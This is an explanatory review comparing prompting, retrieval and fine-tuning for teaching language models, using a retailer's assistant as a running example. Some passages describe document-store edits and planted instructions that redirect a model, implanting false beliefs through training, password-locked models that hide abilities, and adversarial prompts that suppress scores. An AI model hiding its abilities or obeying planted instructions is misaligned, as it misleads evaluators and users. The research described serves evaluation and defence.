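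To tell when a model had learned all it could from its context, Ghosh and colleagues compared its predictions of new strings with its predictions of strings already in the context, which should be about as good as its predictions can get. In most model families the two converged, so more examples could not help. For Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which accept 128,000 tokens, both kinds of prediction then got worse as the prompt approached 77,000 tokens. *CL-bench* found a similar decline in GPT-5.1, a stronger model from 2025, which solved 23.7% of the benchmark's tasks overall but 16.2% of those with contexts longer than 32,000 tokens.

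*An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses reasoning in a simplified model that refines its answer step by step. If the prompt has too few examples, further steps cannot recover the missing information. But a prompt with more examples can do better than one with fewer over a few steps and worse over many, because performance over a long chain depends on whether the repeated refinements remain stable.

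When adding examples to the context doesn't improve a model's accuracy, the cause is partly how developers trained the model. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), a Qwen model classified rows of a data table called Sylvine, getting 60.7% right with 8 examples and 59.9% with 512. A random forest, a standard statistical method, improved from 59.9% to 90.7% on the same rows, so the extra examples contained useful information. After further training designed to improve many-shot learning, the language model got 55.7% right with 8 examples and 84.0% with 512. On another table, the further-trained model's accuracy fell from 96.3% with 256 examples to 82.2% with 512, so the training hadn't made it reliable for every number of examples.

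### Combining the two

Ordinary fine-tuning can make it harder to correct a model later by adding new examples to its context. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned translation models did worse than the original models when the context contained an example very similar to the current input.

One remedy is to fine-tune with examples already in the context, so that the model practises using them. The choice of examples is critical. A model trained with random examples learned to ignore its context, and a closely related example then helped it less than it helped an ordinary fine-tuned model. A model trained with the most similar examples relied too heavily on the context, tended to copy from it, and did worse when nothing similar was available. Malu and colleagues mixed random and similar examples, both within a prompt and from one prompt to the next,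 and got good results whether or not a similar example was available. They tested this on translation, database queries and command parsing, using models with 1 to 8 billion weights.

Researchers can also train the context itself. In *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2026) ran a model on the examples, took the keys and values it stored for them, and adjusted these by gradient descent while keeping the weights fixed. When training on each example, they hid the part of the context that contained its answer so that the model could not copy it. This method outperformed both plain in-context learning and ordinary soft prompts on several collections of tasks, most of which used 10 or 16 examples. A single pass over the examples therefore had not extracted everything useful from them, as Chlon and Huang also inferred from GPT-2's handling of Shakespeare.

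Lu and colleagues compared adjusting the stored context with test-time training, which makes a small LoRA update for each new task while keeping the examples in the context. The two methods were similarly accurate, but adjusting the stored context took less computation because the amount needed grew in proportion to the number of examples rather than the square of that number. Combining the methods worked better than using either alone.

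### What each query costs

Suppose the retailer needs 3,850 sorted messages, the number at which Llama-3.1-8B's performance began to level off, and each is 30 tokens long. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, putting them all in the prompt would cost about 5 cents per query, even with caching.

Using 77 examples similar to each query takes only 2,310 tokens, which cost just under 2 cents. Caching helps little because the examples change with each query, but even at the full rate they cost less than half as much as the long cached prompt. Selecting examples this way was also more accurate in the experiment by Upasani and colleagues.

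Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on all 3,850 messages for 50 epochs would cost about $2.50 at Thinking Machines' rate, but the retailer would depend on a small model and have to retrain it whenever the categories changed.

### Which tasks favour which method

A model learns more from its context when it is given a modest number of facts and asked questions that require reversing or combining them. Context also tends to work better when examples are few. Fine-tuning matches or beats context on tasks such as sorting customer messages, where the format is fixed, the test cases resemble the training data and there are hundreds of examples or more. In *Prompt Refinement or Fine-tuning?*, Giovanni Møller and Maria Aiello (2025) compared methods on 23 social science classification tasks and recommended fine-tuning on task-specific data, although they also found that prompts improved by AI did better than simple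 instructions.

The number of examples needed for training to overtake context varies by task. Chlon and Huang measured it outside language, in predictions of air pressure on wings. A method that looked up similar designs in its context kept improving from 4 designs to 512, but a separate network trained from scratch on the same designs overtook it somewhere between 32 and 128. They also describe a statistical test that compares the two methods on new queries one at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough. When both methods had 128 designs, the test needed at most 66 queries to pick the trained network. A company could use the same test to choose between a prompt and a fine-tune instead of relying on a general rule.

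Nearly all the language models in these comparisons are small by current standards or date from 2024 or earlier. Stronger models may well use long prompts better, as the difference between the two sizes of Gemini suggests, but Ghosh and colleagues expect larger models to gain from fine-tuning too. Outside researchers would find it difficult to test this directly on the strongest current models, because they would need fine-tuning access, which OpenAI, for example, no longer offers to new customers.

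## Can retrieved documents replace training on new knowledge?

Retrieval can replace training when a few passages contain the answer and the search finds them. It is less reliable when a task requires learning a whole system of rules from a document. In the most complete recent comparison, small models did about as well with retrieval as with intensive training on the same documents, and they did best with both.

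### How retrieval works and where it fails

*A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. During indexing, software splits documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector. Passages with similar meanings should get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the software turns it into a vector too, ranks the passages by how well their vectors match, and inserts the best K passages into the context. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, describe this as a function of the question and the document store. With a system prompt S added, it becomes

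response = model([S; R(X, B); X], θ)

Here X is the user's question, B is the document store, and R(X, B) stands for the passages that the search selects.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) used typical retrieval settings in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*. They split Wikipedia articles into passages of 1,000 tokens, each overlapping the next by 300. The embedding model picked 20 passages for each question, and a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and a passage together, kept the best four.

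Splitting a document into passages can separate a rule from its exception. The retailer's policy might say "Customers can return any product within 30 days" at the end of one passage and "This does not apply to opened supplements" at the start of the next. Overlapping the passages helps, but not when the exception is ten pages away.

Embedding represents a whole passage as one vector, which captures its subject better than its details. Last year's returns policy and this year's may have almost the same vector, although only one is in force.

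There is no reliable rule for choosing K, the number of top-ranked passages to include in the prompt. When Ovadia and colleagues varied K from 1 to 5 on an anatomy test, Mistral-7B's accuracy was 61.5%, 68.1%, 63.0%, 64.4% and 62.2%. Some of this variation is probably chance, but they found no pattern across models and subjects that would help predict the best value. Retrieval is less reliable when a question needs several passages. If the search finds each of two necessary passages 90% of the time, independently, it finds both only 81% of the time.

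Even when the search finds the right passage, the model still has to use it. If the search returns the wrong passage, the model will faithfully quote it, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). Retrieval therefore moves part of the reliability problem from the model to the search.

### How fine-tuning stores a fact

Fine-tuning spreads a document's effect over many weights, so there is no passage to look up, correct or delete. The model can also learn the wording without being able to use the fact, as the failures with reversed facts show.

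Ovadia and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained models on news. The training error dropped sharply after each pass through the data, which suggests that the models were memorising the text, but their accuracy on questions about the news improved little. When the researchers added paraphrases of each passage, all three models became more accurate with each increase in the number of paraphrases. They suggest that a model has to see a new fact in many different forms to learn it.

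*Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, 2025) studied a hybrid method that adds retrieved documents to the model as weight changes instead of text. The changes acted mainly through the deeper MLP layers. They gave the model the general content of a document but were of limited use for combining pieces of evidence. But they also made the model more faithful to documents that contradicted its earlier training and less affected by irrelevant ones.

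*From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) argues that a model cannot reason natively over retrieved facts or consolidate them with what it already knows, because the facts remain outside its weights. Experiments by Lampinen and colleagues count against this, since their model drew conclusions more successfully from facts in its context than from facts learned through ordinary fine-tuning. The argument is more convincing for facts that the search fails to return. A fact in the weights is potentially available for every question, while a retrieved fact is available only if the question resembles the passage containing it.

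### Retrieval, training and both together

Early comparisons favoured retrieval by a wide margin. Ovadia and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. Mistral-7B answered 48.1% correctly without help, 87.5% with retrieval, 50.4% after fine-tuning on the articles, and 58.8% when the fine-tuning data also included ten paraphrases of each passage. Adding retrieval to the model trained on paraphrases gave 83.0%, less than retrieval alone. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the articles without paraphrases reduced its accuracy from 35.3% to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

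The test suited retrieval unusually well, because GPT-4 had written each question from a single passage in the document store. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024) compared the methods on less popular knowledge. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites both studies as evidence that it is hard to do better with training than with retrieval.

Yang and colleagues used more than 10,000 harder questions, which required combining several pieces of information about events in 2024. Mistral-7B scored 27.6% without help, 32.0% after training on the articles, 65.4% with retrieval and 81.3% after training on questions and answers. The last score doesn't clearly show that training beats retrieval, because the training questions came from the same passages as the test questions. The model may have learned many of the tested facts directly, and unlike the model with retrieval, it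 also practised the test format. The 32.0% score may understate what training on the articles can achieve, because Yang and colleagues applied LoRA only to the query and value matrices of the attention layers, whereas Tang's results suggest that stored documents have most of their effect in the MLP layers.

Han and colleagues made a more demanding comparison, using two models with 8 billion weights and three collections of documents. QuaLITY has 4,609 questions about fictional stories, LongHealth has 400 about medical records, and FinanceBench has 150 about financial documents. For retrieval, an embedding model chose 128 passages and a reranker kept eight.

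| Test | Model | Retrieval | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuaLITY | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| QuaLITY | Qwen3 8B | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| LongHealth | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| LongHealth | Qwen3 8B | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| FinanceBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| FinanceBench | Qwen3 8B | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

Training beat retrieval in five of the six rows, but mostly by small margins. On FinanceBench, a difference of 4.6 percentage points amounts to about seven questions. Combining the methods helped more clearly, scoring an average of 5.9 points higher than retrieval alone.

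For this training, Llama 3.1 8B wrote questions about the documents, and larger models wrote answers with explanations, as well as new documents that restated the originals in different ways. For QuaLITY, Han and colleagues used up to 700 million tokens of this synthetic text, about 400 times as much as in the original stories. Earlier methods, which used only questions or only rewritten documents, had stopped improving before they matched retrieval, but a mixture of the two kept improving. Giving the generator a specific question to focus on for each rewritten document made the documents more varied and also improved the results.

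Han and colleagues suggest that the documents mainly supply facts, while the questions also teach the model how to recall them. In support of this, adding questions about medical records to the rewritten stories improved the model's answers about the stories, although those questions contained no information about the stories. Questions about the stories themselves helped more. Part of the trained models' advantage may therefore come from practice at answering questions, which the retrieval-only models did not get. This might also explain why combining training with retrieval helped here but not in the experiment by Ovadia and colleagues, who trained only on articles and their paraphrases.

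The largest training run would take about 18.5 hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor, at its theoretical maximum speed. Real runs take longer, but the cost is still modest. Having to retrain is a more serious drawback for the retailer. If its returns policy changed, it would have to generate new material and train the model again, whereas with retrieval an employee would only have to replace a file. Han and colleagues also note that they did not study in depth how much existing knowledge the models lost.

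### Learning a language from one book

Learning a skill from a document is much harder for a model than looking up a fact. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can learn to translate Kalamang from reference materials. The language has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet, and was chosen because models could have learned very little of it in training. The models received a linguist's grammar, a word list and a small collection of translated sentences. Their translations to and from Kalamang were partly correct but worse than those of a person who had learned from the same materials.

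A model can translate a language after reading a grammar book, but *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) questions whether this is strong evidence that a document can teach a skill. The researchers separated the book's translated example sentences from its explanations of grammar and found that almost all the improvement in translation came from the examples. Fine-tuning a small conventional translation model on such sentences gave results comparable to those of a large language model given the whole book.

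The models therefore seem to have used the book mostly as a source of words and phrases to match. This is still learning from context, but it is closer to many-shot prompting than to studying grammar. Grammatical information was more helpful for tasks that depend on it directly, such as labelling the grammatical role of each part of a word, so the finding doesn't show that explanations are useless. It concerns models from 2024 or earlier. Mai and Attia (2025), in *HELM Long Context*, list the Kalamang test among benchmarks of long-context ability and caution that a model which accepts long inputs may not use them well.

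### Learning new rules from the context

*CL-bench* tests a wider range of skills and doesn't require the model to search, since each context contains everything it needs. Experts invented legal systems, programming languages and product manuals, or altered existing ones, and wrote tasks that depend on them. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, GPT-5.1, the best model, solved about 24% of the tasks that required applying new rules or carrying out procedures, but only 18.1% of those that required working out a law from data or acting in a simulated environment.

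These scores probably understate how well the models learn. Tasks have an average of 16.6 criteria, and a solution fails if it misses any of them. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of such tasks.

A faulty search cannot explain the mistakes. Among GPT-5.1's failed solutions, 55.3% ignored relevant material in the context and 61.5% misapplied it, with many doing both. In one task, the model had to plan a drone delivery using the documentation for an invented control system. The user asked for a function that would bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro noticed that no such function existed, but its alternative plan left out the request for airspace clearance that the same documentation required.

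Attempts to improve these results by processing the context differently have had limited success. *From Context to Skills* (2026) extracted explicit skills from each context and gave them to the model, which raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.1% to 25.8% in the paper's own tests. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve existing methods and found little gain over putting the full context in the prompt. It also found that 95.5% of the requirements it examined came from the task or its context, mostly from explicit statements, so the models had usually received the information they needed. The best of ten models solved 19.3% of the 405 tasks in *CL-bench Life* (2026), a successor benchmark that uses material such as group chats and personal records.

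Newer models are probably better at this. EBR-bench, run by the research group Epoch AI, measures how much a model improves over ten plays of a board game. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans on EBR-bench* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially. Learning a game through practice differs from learning rules from a manual, but the result suggests that the CL-bench scores of 2025 models may not be a lasting limit.

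### How firmly a model holds a new fact

A model may repeat a claim from its prompt and abandon it as soon as someone objects. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this with 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news to the statement that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three ways of implanting a claim in Llama 3.3 70B:

- For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and used the most effective one.
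- For editing, they used AlphaEdit, a method that calculates a targeted change to the weights for each statement.
- For training, they fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 40,000 generated documents that treated the claim as true, such as news articles and textbook pages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They use "belief depth" to mean how far a model treats an implanted claim like genuine knowledge. They measured it by checking whether the model applied the claim in related tasks, whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal vectors for the claim resembled those for true statements.

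Prompting and training both did well in related tasks. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F would use the higher temperature when writing software for an oven. Editing mostly failed, often changing the answer to one kind of question but not to others.

The difference between prompting and training showed when the models were challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another test, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Models that had only read the claim in a prompt often gave it up, while trained models usually stood by it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. Letting a trained Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, didn't consistently make it less likely to stand by the claim either.

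Training was less effective for claims that contradicted basic knowledge. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Evidence from inside the model is mixed. Slocum and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, to distinguish true statements from false ones. Standard probes usually classified the implanted claims as true after either prompting or training. Stricter probes, trained on a smaller model specifically to identify implanted falsehoods, detected most of them. They missed only the most plausible claims implanted by training, including every claim about events after the model's original training data ended. But a probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to truth. For instance, the generated documents contained more expressions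 of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have detected that difference.

The challenge was arguably harder on the prompted models, because an instruction to use common sense competes with the system prompt, and the model may be right to follow that instruction. Most of the claims in the experiment also conflicted with the model's training. The retailer's delivery times and prices do not conflict with anything the model has learned, so it has less reason to abandon them when a customer objects.

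### A document store that changes every day

In the formula for retrieval, the response depends on the document store B as well as on the model's weights θ and the system prompt S. Anyone who can edit the store can therefore change the model's behaviour without changing the weights or the prompt.

The effect can reach questions unrelated to the edited document. Suppose a customer asks about returning an opened bottle of vitamins, and the search keeps the two highest-scoring passages. These are the general returns policy, at 0.82, and the exception for opened supplements, at 0.80, so the model correctly says that the shop won't take the bottle back. The next day, the marketing team adds a page about the shop's "no-quibble returns", which scores 0.81 and replaces the exception in the context. The model now says that the customer can return the bottle, although the policy hasn't changed and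 the exception is still in the document store.

New documents can change a model's behaviour as well as its factual answers. The retailer's system prompt tells the assistant to refer medical questions to a doctor or pharmacist, but a supplier's product sheet might say that the tablets are safe with blood-pressure medication. Whether the assistant refers the customer or repeats the sheet's claim depends on the model's training and on the wording. A document could even contain instructions for the model.

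A test of the assistant on Monday therefore tests one model, one system prompt and one version of the document store. To reproduce a particular answer later, the retailer would need to have kept the passages that the model received with the question. To find out how the assistant would have answered other questions that day, the retailer would need a copy of the whole store, the same embedding model and reranker, and the same settings for splitting and K.

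## How much ability can better prompts bring out of a model compared with further training?

On several tasks, automatically rewritten prompts have raised a small model's scores more than reinforcement learning did, with far fewer attempts. But the gains vary widely and tend not to carry over to other tasks. Training has done more to improve long reasoning, and it is a better way to find out whether a model has an ability it doesn't show.

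### Letting a model rewrite the prompt

Finding the best prompt is NP-hard in the worst case, but software can often improve one by trial and error. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced a method that several other groups have since tested. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, starts with a simple prompt, a set of example tasks and a limit on the number of attempts. It then repeats four steps:

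1. It picks one of the prompts found so far and runs the model with it on a few tasks.
2. It collects the model's output, the scores and any comments from the grading software, such as error messages.
3. A language model reads this record, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. GEPA tries the new prompt on the same tasks. If the score improves, GEPA tests the prompt on a larger validation set and adds it to the collection.

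When the attempts run out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score. The model's weights never change.

The rule for picking a prompt in the first step keeps ideas that work only in some cases. Suppose the retailer tests three prompts on four messages. A handles the two messages about parcels, B handles those two and one about dosages, and C handles only the one about diets. GEPA drops A because B handles everything A does and more. It keeps C despite its low average because no other prompt handles the diet message. B is best on three messages and C on one, so GEPA picks B three times as often. In a test on four tasks, this rule produced an average gain of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 6 from always rewriting the best prompt.

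One of the prompts began as a one-line instruction to write a search query from a question and a document summary. GEPA's final version specified that the query should find what the first search had missed, and included examples, such as searching for the album when the summary covers only a song. The model could already write such queries, but the original prompt did not specify that it should.

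### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning, on the small model Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task to train a LoRA. GEPA used 1,839 to 7,051 attempts per task, mostly to check new prompts on the validation set.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
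| HotpotQA, questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer, checking claims against several documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA, delegating requests without revealing private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench, following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math, mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
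| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA's prompts did better than fine-tuning with GRPO on five of the six tasks. On IFBench, GEPA found its final prompt after 678 attempts, while GRPO used about 35 times as many. GRPO gave similar results with full fine-tuning, so LoRA doesn't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that GEPA learns more from each attempt, because it can use error messages that identify the exact mistake, while GRPO uses only a score.

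The comparison doesn't show how much training could have improved the model. GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench, so a longer or better-tuned run might have done much more. The original prompts were also very simple, which left GEPA a lot of room to improve them. GRPO did better than GEPA on AIME, where the task is obvious and the mathematics is the hard part, although the test has only 30 problems.

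GEPA also works on models whose weights users can't change. It raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score on the same tasks from 53.0 to 65.2. When GPT-4.1 mini used the prompts GEPA had found for Qwen3 8B, its average rose to 62.0.

### Later tests of optimised prompts

Research from 2026 confirms that GEPA can help, but the gains depend heavily on the task, the model and the starting prompt. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tried it on two newer models that reason before answering. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, it raised DeepSeek V4 Flash from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen3.8-27B from 82.8% to 90.4%. DeepSeek's gain came mainly from finishing its answers in a form the grading software could read, while Qwen solved more problems correctly.

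GEPA improved neither model on HotpotQA, where Qwen3 8B had gained 20 points. In this version of the test, the prompt already contained the necessary paragraphs along with eight irrelevant ones. The models didn't have to search for documents, so better instructions could help them less.

A carefully written starting prompt also leaves less room for improvement. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA rewrote a hand-tuned prompt for a model that reviews another model's use of software tools. The new prompt was about 4.5 times as long and raised two measures of accuracy by 1.5 and 2.8 points.

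Optimised prompts often don't transfer to other tasks. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), they raised scores by an average of 7.1 points on the task they were written for and lowered them by 0.3 on others, although two instruction-following tasks shared large gains. Transfer between models is uncertain too. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that prompts from the optimiser GEPA worked best on DeepSeek-V3.2, the model GEPA had used to find them, but hand-written prompts did better on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper's reported scores are all multiples of 1/36, so its tests were probably small.

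Some apparent gains are just luck. If software tries k prompts on n validation examples and none is really better than the original, the best one will still appear to gain roughly

(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

where σ measures how much the difference between two prompts' scores varies from one example to the next. Giummarra and colleagues applied this to SkillOpt, a method that edits a document of advice placed in the model's context. With 50 validation problems, 20 candidates and σ = 0.24, chance alone would produce an apparent gain of about 8 points. SkillOpt had gained 6 points on the validation problems for DeepSeek, and the gain shrank to 0.4 on new ones.

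### Persuading people about politics

Software can score most of these tasks automatically, but *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of prompting and training on how much a model persuades people. Its experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a model argued for it in conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

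Each model received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could, while others specified a strategy, such as telling stories or presenting facts and evidence.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) | Did the persuading model's weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts-and-evidence prompt instead of the basic one | 2.29 | No |
| Selecting the best of several replies, Llama models | 2.32 | No |
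| Selecting the best of several replies, commercial models | 0.63 | No |
| Fine-tuning Llama models on persuasive conversations | 0.26, not statistically significant | Yes |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | Yes |

The facts-and-evidence prompt was 27% more persuasive than the basic one. Some strategies from research on human persuasion did worse than the basic prompt.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment made no clear difference to how persuasive they were. Selecting the best of several replies worked much better for the Llama models. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The study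 counts this as post-training, but it changed only the weights of the model that judged the replies.

The prompt therefore did more than the researchers' fine-tuning, but less than OpenAI's training between the two versions of GPT-4o. Outsiders don't know what that training contained. The newer version's advantage was largest with the facts-and-evidence prompt, so the training seems to have improved its response to prompts as well.

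Prompting and fine-tuning also affected accuracy. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. The newer version's claims were also less accurate than the older version's, by 12.5 percentage points. Fine-tuning the Llama models on persuasive conversations raised the accuracy of their claims by 4.9 points.

### Converting gains into training compute

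Gains on different tests are hard to compare, since five points may be easy to achieve on one test and very hard on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the computing power used to train a model that uses the technique. C′ is the computing power needed to train a model that performs as well without it. If C′/C is 5, the technique improves performance as much as using five times the computing power for initial training.

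| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Fine-tuning to use tools such as a calculator | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
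| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of these values are lower bounds. If a small model using a technique outperforms a model trained with 20 times the compute, the technique is worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute, but the comparison doesn't show how much more. Davidson and colleagues took the results from other papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. Each technique also helps mainly with certain tasks, whereas more initial training helps with nearly all of them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarised the review as a typical gain equivalent to about five times the training compute, for less than 1% of the original training compute.

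Developers have since trained models to reason step by step without being told to. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the gain from the first such models at around 10 on three tests of science and mathematics. This estimate combines the effects of reasoning training and longer answers, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures for prompting.

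Prompting recovers only part of that gain. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) tested techniques such as chain-of-thought prompts and multiple samples on Llama-3.3-70B. These techniques improved the model, but it still struggled to beat a Llama 70B model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. It was competitive only when both models used very little computation per question.

Some reasoning ability is nonetheless present before this training. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), starting the response with a few well-chosen tokens improved the reasoning of two base models. These tokens worked better than openings written by GEPA, even though GEPA's search used correct answers and the search for the tokens did not. GEPA ran only once per model, but the result shows that even a sophisticated search can miss a better prompt.

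### Why evaluators also fine-tune models

A company that tests a model for dangerous abilities needs to know the most the model can do. Giummarra and colleagues use the term headroom for the difference between the best score any prompt could achieve and the current prompt's score. Nobody can measure headroom directly, because finding a better prompt shows only that the headroom was at least as large as the improvement.

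The wrong prompt can hide an ability almost completely. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse to find instructions that lowered scores without misstating the task. GEPA added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and GPT-5 mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%. Most of the model's responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

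Fine-tuning is another way to look for a hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tested whether fine-tuning could recover the full ability without the password.

By one definition, a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt doesn't supply the ability itself, so it can ask a model to translate like a professional but can't include a French–English dictionary. It is harder to tell whether a scaffold, a program that prompts a model, often several times, and processes its answers, supplies the ability. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), scaffolds written by stronger models improved GPT-5.4 mini far more than those it wrote for itself. Part of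 the improvement came from ordinary code that solved predictable parts of the problem.

For programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of a locked model's hidden performance. One answer can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one subject usually unlocked others, even when each had its own password.

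The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Training on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama 7B's own level but often left them far below their full ability, however many examples the researchers used. Evaluators may face the same difficulty if a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who write the examples. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the programming ability without any example answers. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model hardly ever produced a correct solution to reward.

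Greenblatt and colleagues consider their models a poor test of prompting because they made no special effort to protect the locks against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning and also tested models with a stronger kind of lock. Prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered programming ability behind the stronger lock.

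A low score after fine-tuning is therefore better evidence that a model lacks an ability than a low score after prompting alone. It is still not proof, since a naturally hidden ability may be harder to unlock than one that researchers have hidden on purpose. Extensive fine-tuning may also teach the model something new, in which case the score overstates what a user could get from it by prompting. This overstatement matters less for models with published weights, because their users can fine-tune them too.

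### When a prompt is enough

A prompt can't make up for a large difference in ability between models. In *HALLMARK* (2026), optimising the prompt with GEPA made Claude Haiku 4.5 better at verifying citations, but the model didn't match the strongest models using the default prompt. Optimising their prompts as well would probably have widened the gap.

Rewriting a prompt after a failure also requires some understanding of what went wrong. Sharma and Chopra found that when models wrote code in obscure programming languages, adding a written critique to the error messages brought no benefit but doubled the computation. The model that wrote the critique probably knew too little about the languages to help.

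Prompt optimisation has an advantage over reinforcement learning when there are few examples, because a single failure can suggest a useful instruction. More examples don't always help. *p1* (2026) found that whether prompt optimisation succeeds depends on how the scores vary, and got better results with a smaller set of informative examples.

Extra prompt optimisation can also stop helping. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) used GEPA to prepare a prompt before reinforcement learning, and a larger GEPA budget barely changed the final score, from 18.7% to 18.5%. Alternating between the two methods throughout training reached 22.9%.

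In a separate test on difficult HoVer problems, reinforcement learning alone reached 16.4%, adding GEPA afterwards raised this to 19.3%, and alternating between the two reached 21.2%. The weights from the alternating method scored only 17.9% with a prompt optimised for the original model. The prompt and the weights had adapted to each other, so replacing either one may lose part of their combined benefit.

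On long tasks, optimised prompts can turn into notes about particular cases. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) applied GEPA to an agent that completes tasks on the command line. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 195, including exact file paths and the output the automatic checker looked for. Such notes are useful if the same task comes up again, but are unlikely to help much with a new one.

Scaffolds can help with long tasks in a way that training doesn't easily replace. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained models to perform as well without a scaffold as another model did with one. Models of the same size always fell short, but larger models and those that wrote longer chains of thought came closer or caught up. By contrast, when Ye and colleagues distilled ordinary prompts into models' weights, the trained models outperformed the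 prompted ones. The results probably differ because a scaffold gives the model more steps in which to compute an answer, and new weights alone do not.

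## Can a prompt change a model's values and character as training does?

A prompt can give a chat model a different character, but only while the prompt is in the context, whereas training can change how the model behaves without it. In one large comparison, prompts changed models' character more effectively than fine-tuning on a small dataset. Eight bad examples in the context can even lead some models to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, though other models show no such effect. Researchers first found this effect after fine-tuning models on thousands of examples.

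### Propensity and ability

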